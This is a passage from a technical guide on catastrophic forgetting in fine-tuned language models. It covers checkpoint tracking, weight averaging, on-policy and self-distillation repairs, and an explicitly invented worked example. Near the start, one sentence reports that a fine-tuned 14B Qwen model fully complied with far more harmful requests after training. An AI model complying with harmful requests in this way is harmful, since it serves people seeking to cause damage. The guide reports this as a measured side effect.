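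A small learning rate makes the period of low scores last longer. After one epoch at 0.00001, the 14B model scored 40.5 on IFEval, compared with 54.3 at 0.00005, and a second epoch at the lower rate raised the score only to 41.6. These base models were learning a new way of answering, which takes a larger change than adding a skill to a model that already answers well, so these scores don't necessarily contradict the advice to prefer low rates. A developer who uses a low rate on long chains of thought should expect to train for longer before judging the result.

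Some losses remain even when most scores recover. Granite-4.1-8B-Base's MATH-500 score fell from 74.5 to 20.1 and then rose to 92.9, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 26.5 and recovered only to 42.3. The 14B Qwen model became less safe. It fully complied with 20.0% of a set of harmful requests before training and 53.7% afterward. Training on the same solutions without the chains of thought raised the rate only to 23.3%.

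### Telling a dip from lasting damage

Coding scores did not fully recover in the NuminaMath runs. The 14B model's score fell to 6.5 by step 40, then rose to about 20 by step 320 and stayed there, far below where it started. The 8B model's score stayed at or below 10 from step 160 onward.

Shorter answers are a good sign only when accuracy also rises. In these runs, answer length would have been misleading. The 14B model's coding answers shrank from 9,400 tokens at step 40 to 2,800 at the end, much as they would during a recovery, but the score stayed low.

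The training data are the first clue to whether a dip is likely to be temporary. A model has to learn to produce long chains of thought in stages. When Ren and colleagues removed them and kept the plain solutions, the 14B model's coding score was no more than 2 points below its starting value at any saved checkpoint. A deep fall after training on short answers is therefore more likely to come from bad data or too high a learning rate.

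To track a dip, the developer needs checkpoints at roughly doubling intervals, for example at steps 10, 20, 40 and 80, with extra ones during warmup. A dip can fall between two checkpoints. In the 16-epoch run with cosine decay, the coding score was 35.9 at step 20 and 40.8 at step 40, and neither score showed a collapse. But warmup lasted twice as long in that run, so the model probably reached its low point between those steps.

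The figures that matter at each checkpoint are the score, the share of answers that hit the length limit, and the accuracy of the finished answers compared with the starting model's accuracy on the same questions. More training will probably help if most of the drop in score comes from unfinished answers and their share is falling, but probably not if the model finishes its answers and gets them wrong.

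The learning rate schedule can also make a temporary loss look permanent. Near the end of a cosine schedule the learning rate is almost zero, so scores level off whether or not the model has more to learn. The 8B NuminaMath run is convincing evidence of a lasting loss because its coding score had already leveled off by step 160, when the learning rate was still above 90% of its peak. If scores were rising until the rate became small, the developer should start again from the original model with a longer schedule. If they were flat while the rate was still high, a longer run on the same data is unlikely to recover the loss.

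## Repairing a model that has already lost ability

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model, and may not have the budget for another run, can often repair the model instead. Most repairs use the weights, answers or scores of the starting model, which still has the lost ability.

### The order to try repairs in

The cheapest repairs need no training, only tests, so it makes sense to start with them.

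| Repair | Cost | If it works | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Tests only | Training went on too long | The loss came early, so the data or learning rate is a likelier cause |
| Average the weights with the starting model | Tests only | The weights moved further than they needed to | Says little about the cause |
| Train briefly on the starting model's own answers | A short run | The ability was hidden | The run was too short, or the loss is real |
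| Distil on-policy from the starting model | A longer run using both models | Most of the ability was still there | The loss is probably real, or the old and new skills conflict |
| Discard the run, fix the data and train again | A full run and the work on the data | The data or settings caused the loss | The new skill may be hard to learn without a loss |

Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps mainly when the score on the target task had leveled off while other scores kept falling. It is unlikely to help if heavy forgetting began early, as in Joshi and colleagues' runs, or if the scores were still recovering from an early dip.

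The table lists repairs in order of cost, but the results of the checks may justify skipping rows. If the training data contain many wrong answers with a common pattern, the developer should go straight to the last row, because repairs on general prompts are unlikely to correct false tax rules the model has learned.

### How weight averaging works

Weight averaging, the simplest form of model merging, combines each weight in the fine-tuned model with the same weight in the starting model:

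θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_start + α θ_tuned

An α of 0 gives the starting model and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one, though some papers reverse this. With α = 0.5, a weight that went from 0.20 to 0.26 during fine-tuning becomes 0.23. For a LoRA model, multiplying the added weights by α has the same effect.

The toy model from the section on forgetting shows why this can work. Its weights went from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Its new output should be 3, and its old output should be 2.

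| α | Weights | New output | Old output | Squared error, new | Squared error, old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Halfway between the two models, the squared error on the new skill has fallen by 75%, while only 25% of the damage to the old skill has occurred. Squared error grows slowly near the right answer and faster further away, so the first half of the change brings most of the benefit and little of the harm.

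This argument assumes that the loss changes smoothly between the two models. In a real network, thousands of weights work together, so mixing two good sets of weights can produce a bad model.

### Mixed results from averaging

*ORBIT* (2026) traces this use of averaging to a 2022 paper by Wortsman and colleagues. Developers now often use it to recover general skills after fine-tuning, though *Model Merging* (2026) suggests that researchers have studied this use less systematically than other uses.

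Harmon and colleagues concluded that merging doesn't reliably reduce forgetting, but their results vary a great deal between models. The best case was OpenThinker-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on worked reasoning. These are MMLU scores after their correction for lucky guesses:

| Model | All subjects | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.1 | 65.3 |
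| OpenThinker-7B | 60.0 | 72.1 |
| 80% instruct model, 20% OpenThinker | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| 20% instruct model, 80% OpenThinker | 62.6 | 63.1 |

The mixture with 80% of the instruct model kept about 70% of the gain in mathematics and removed the overall loss. This is a good repair, but it could be luck because several other attempts failed. The mixture with 20% of the instruct model was worse at mathematics than either original model, so scores don't always change smoothly between the two models.

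Averaging failed for OpenThinker3-7B. The same two proportions gave overall scores of 31.7 and 24.9, while both original models scored above 60. The merged models often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the two models' weights had moved too far apart. They also note that they merged only two models at a time, whereas earlier studies often merged eight or more.

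*CapTrack* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on legal data and compared three repair methods: plain averaging, TIES (which keeps only the largest weight changes), and DARE (which drops changes at random and enlarges the rest). With every method, recovering the old skills meant losing some of the new one.

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a better trade-off in a model that links images and text. After the model was fine-tuned on one set of bird photographs, equal averaging raised its score on a different set of birds from 71.6 to 82.3 and its score on the trained set from 91.1 to 91.5. This was a single run with one model, and recognizing birds doesn't require long answers.

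Small differences between mixtures are easy to overinterpret. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) tested four values of α on a very small language model. The best average score, at α = 0.875, was less than 0.2 points above the worst, at α = 0.75. That difference is probably noise, so a developer should choose α on one set of questions and confirm the result on another.

If the starting model was a base model, the developer's instruct version of it may be more useful to merge with. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026), for example, merges a clinical Llama model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

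### On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation trains the damaged model on text it writes itself, with the starting model as the teacher. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from an AI company, describes the method. For repair, it works like this:

1. The damaged model answers a prompt that calls for the lost ability.
2. The starting model reads that answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
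3. Each token gets the score ln P₀ − ln P, where P₀ is the starting model's probability and P the damaged model's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a prompt asks for an answer entirely in lowercase, and the damaged model usually begins with a capital letter anyway:

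| First token | Damaged model | Starting model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 80% | 2% | −3.69 |
| the | 10% | 90% | +2.20 |
| anything else | 10% | 8% | −0.22 |

The average score is −2.75 when each token is weighted by how often the damaged model generates it. This average is the negative of the KL divergence from the damaged model to the starting model, so raising it brings the two models closer together. Every score is zero when the models match.

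The scores show where an answer went wrong. In one example, a small Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. A larger Qwen model penalized the words that began the mistaken reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what came before.

The method needs prompts and access to the starting model's token probabilities, but not correct answers or any of the original training data. It can also be quick. In a separate test, Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen3-8B-Base at mathematics, then distilled the improved model into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the improved model in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for the reinforcement learning.

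Distillation can only raise the probability of tokens that the damaged model still writes at least occasionally. In the example, the model would learn very slowly if it wrote "the" only once in a million answers. A quick recovery is therefore evidence that the model still had the ability before distillation.

Ordinary SFT on the starting model's answers is simpler than on-policy distillation, but it can make the model drift. When Thinking Machines ran SFT on Qwen3-32B using the model's own unfiltered answers, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The weight updates cancel only on average, so each finite batch moves the model slightly, and the fixed answers then no longer come from the current model. On-policy distillation avoids this drift because the current model keeps generating new answers and the teacher doesn't change. SFT on the starting model's answers restored much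 of the lost ability in the May experiments, but the Thinking Machines result is a reason to keep such a run short.

### Repairing a model trained on company documents

Thinking Machines tested the repair on an assistant that had to know the company's internal documents. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an instruct model, either on documents alone or on a mix of 70% documents and 30% chat, with Qwen3-8B's own answers as the chat data. They then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the model trained on the mix, using general chat prompts and no company documents.

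| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered 4 of the 6 points the mixed version had lost on IFEval. The model kept all the new knowledge, and its score on the documents rose by 5 points, possibly because it became better at answering questions.

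However, the loss that distillation repaired was small, because the chat data had already prevented most of the damage. The article gives no result for distilling the documents-only version, which had lost 40 points. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so a change of a few points is uncertain. The article also gives no mathematics or coding scores for these models.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same repair on larger losses of ability. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one new task at a time, then distilled the starting model into it using general prompts. Each cell shows the new-task score, then the average score on six older tests.

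| New task | Starting model | After SFT | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 66.0 / 60.2 |
| Tool use | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 63.1 / 63.7 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 35.6 / 62.6 |

The repair preserved almost all of the new skills. It recovered about 80% of the ability lost in tool-use training, but only about half of that lost in the other two kinds of training. The largest remaining loss was in instruction following. Chemistry training had lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 35.3, and the repair raised it only to 52.9.

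This is the best evidence for the repair because a different group tested it on three tasks and found the same pattern. It also suggests that developers should expect a partial recovery.

### Retraining with self-distillation

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly propose avoiding the damage by using SDFT, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that is given the demonstration. On the same three tasks, SDFT scored 70.2, 70.6 and 40.2, higher than SFT on each, and the average on the older tests stayed at 64.5 or above.

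The method works because a model can often use a demonstration it couldn't have written. On the tool-use task, the starting model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when it saw the demonstration. Its answers with the demonstration were also much closer to its usual output than the answers of a model after SFT.

SDFT even helped a reasoning model learn from answers that contained no reasoning. Ordinary SFT on medical answers lowered OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%, and the model's answers kept most of their length.

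SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much compute as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from a demonstration in its prompt. It also had difficulty teaching long reasoning to a model that didn't already do it. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", although its prompt included no such text.

Related work supports the emphasis on fresh answers. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model that learned from its own current answers to coding problems forgot less than one that ran SFT on its teacher's successful answers. But *iSDFT* (2026) cites a later study in which on-policy self-distillation increased forgetting over a series of tasks. On-policy self-distillation therefore needs a test of older skills after every run, as SFT does.

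### Keeping both models

A developer who can't repair the weights can use the fine-tuned model and the starting model together to produce each answer. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model answers first, then the starting model is given that answer and writes the final one. The table shows averages over eight pairs of models for mathematics and eight for coding. The 7B mathematics models all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

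| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, coding models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |

Combining the two models kept most of what each did best, even when one question required both skills. However, the developer has to run both models and generate two answers to every question. The starting model is also instructed to trust the first answer unless it finds a concrete error, so it can accept a convincing mistake.

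*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small correction network to the fine-tuned model, and a gate that uses the prompt to set the strength of the correction. A second network, trained on other repaired models, generates the correction network and the gate without any training on the new model. The starting models were the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA on narrow tasks.

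The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' general score and kept 99.5% of the new-task score. Before the repair they scored about 82% of the base models' average, so the repair recovered roughly 60% of the loss. Some of this recovery may be new learning, because the correction networks train on labeled general examples and several scores ended above the base model's. For LoRA models, a simpler option is to switch off the added weights for prompts outside the new task.

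### When repair is the wrong choice

If the starting model does the target task better than the fine-tuned model, as can happen after SFT on a weaker teacher's answers, it is better to keep using the starting model than to repair the fine-tuned one.

Repair can also undo what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. When Tang and colleagues applied the *HyperRepair* correction to every prompt, general scores rose but scores on the new tasks fell. If a company fine-tunes a model to give brief answers, distilling it from the talkative starting model on ordinary chat will tend to make it talkative again. A developer should test the target skill after every repair and leave out of the repair data any prompts on which the two models are supposed to differ.

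Even a successful repair may not be worth the effort. If the developer still has the data and can afford another run, rerunning SFT at a lower learning rate may cost less than distillation and avoid the loss of ability.

### An illustrative decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter instruct model on 12,000 open answers about tax law. Its tax-law score rises from 58 to 64, but its mathematics score falls from 71 to 62. On the 1,000 mathematics questions, 130 answers are newly wrong and 40 are newly right, so a paired test clearly confirms the loss.

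The developer decides in advance that an acceptable model must keep at least 5 of the 6 points gained in tax law and lose no more than 1 point in mathematics. The developer then looks for the cause.

| Check | Illustrative result | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct chat template and a high length limit | Mathematics still 9 points lower | The test is fair |
| 200 demonstrations checked | 8 wrong, with no pattern | Errors are an unlikely cause |
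| Teacher tested on both skills | Better than the starting model at both | The teacher isn't too weak |
| Median length of mathematics answers | Down from 620 tokens to 190 | The model has copied the short tax answers |
| Openings from the starting model's solutions | Accuracy rises to 69, compared with 63 for teacher-style openings | Much of the ability is hidden |
| Other skills | Coding down 7 points, short factual answers down 1 | Long answers suffer most |

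The likely cause is a habit of answering too briefly, so a repair has a good chance. The developer tries the options in order of cost:

| Illustrative candidate | Tax law | Mathematics | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint from halfway through training | 61.5 | 64.0 | Reject |
| Average with α = 0.75 | 63.0 | 64.5 | Reject |
| Average with α = 0.5 | 61.5 | 67.5 | Reject |
| Brief SFT on the starting model's chat answers | 63.2 | 68.8 | Continue |
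| On-policy distillation from the starting model | 63.5 | 70.4 | Accept, pending a new test |

The brief SFT run recovers 6.8 of the 9 points lost in mathematics without any mathematics in its training data, but this still doesn't meet the limit. The recovery confirms that most of the ability was hidden and makes distillation worth doing.

Choosing the best of five candidates by their scores on the same questions makes it look slightly better than it is, so the developer tests the distilled model on 1,000 new mathematics questions. It gets 41 questions wrong that the starting model got right, and 36 right that the starting model got wrong. The measured loss is 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 1.2 to a loss of 2.2. Its tax law and coding scores also hold up on new questions, so the developer releases it.

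If distillation had restored mathematics but lowered the tax law score to 60, the developer would have discarded the run. The developer would then have had the original instruct model restate the tax answers with their reasoning written out, and started the next attempt from that same model.
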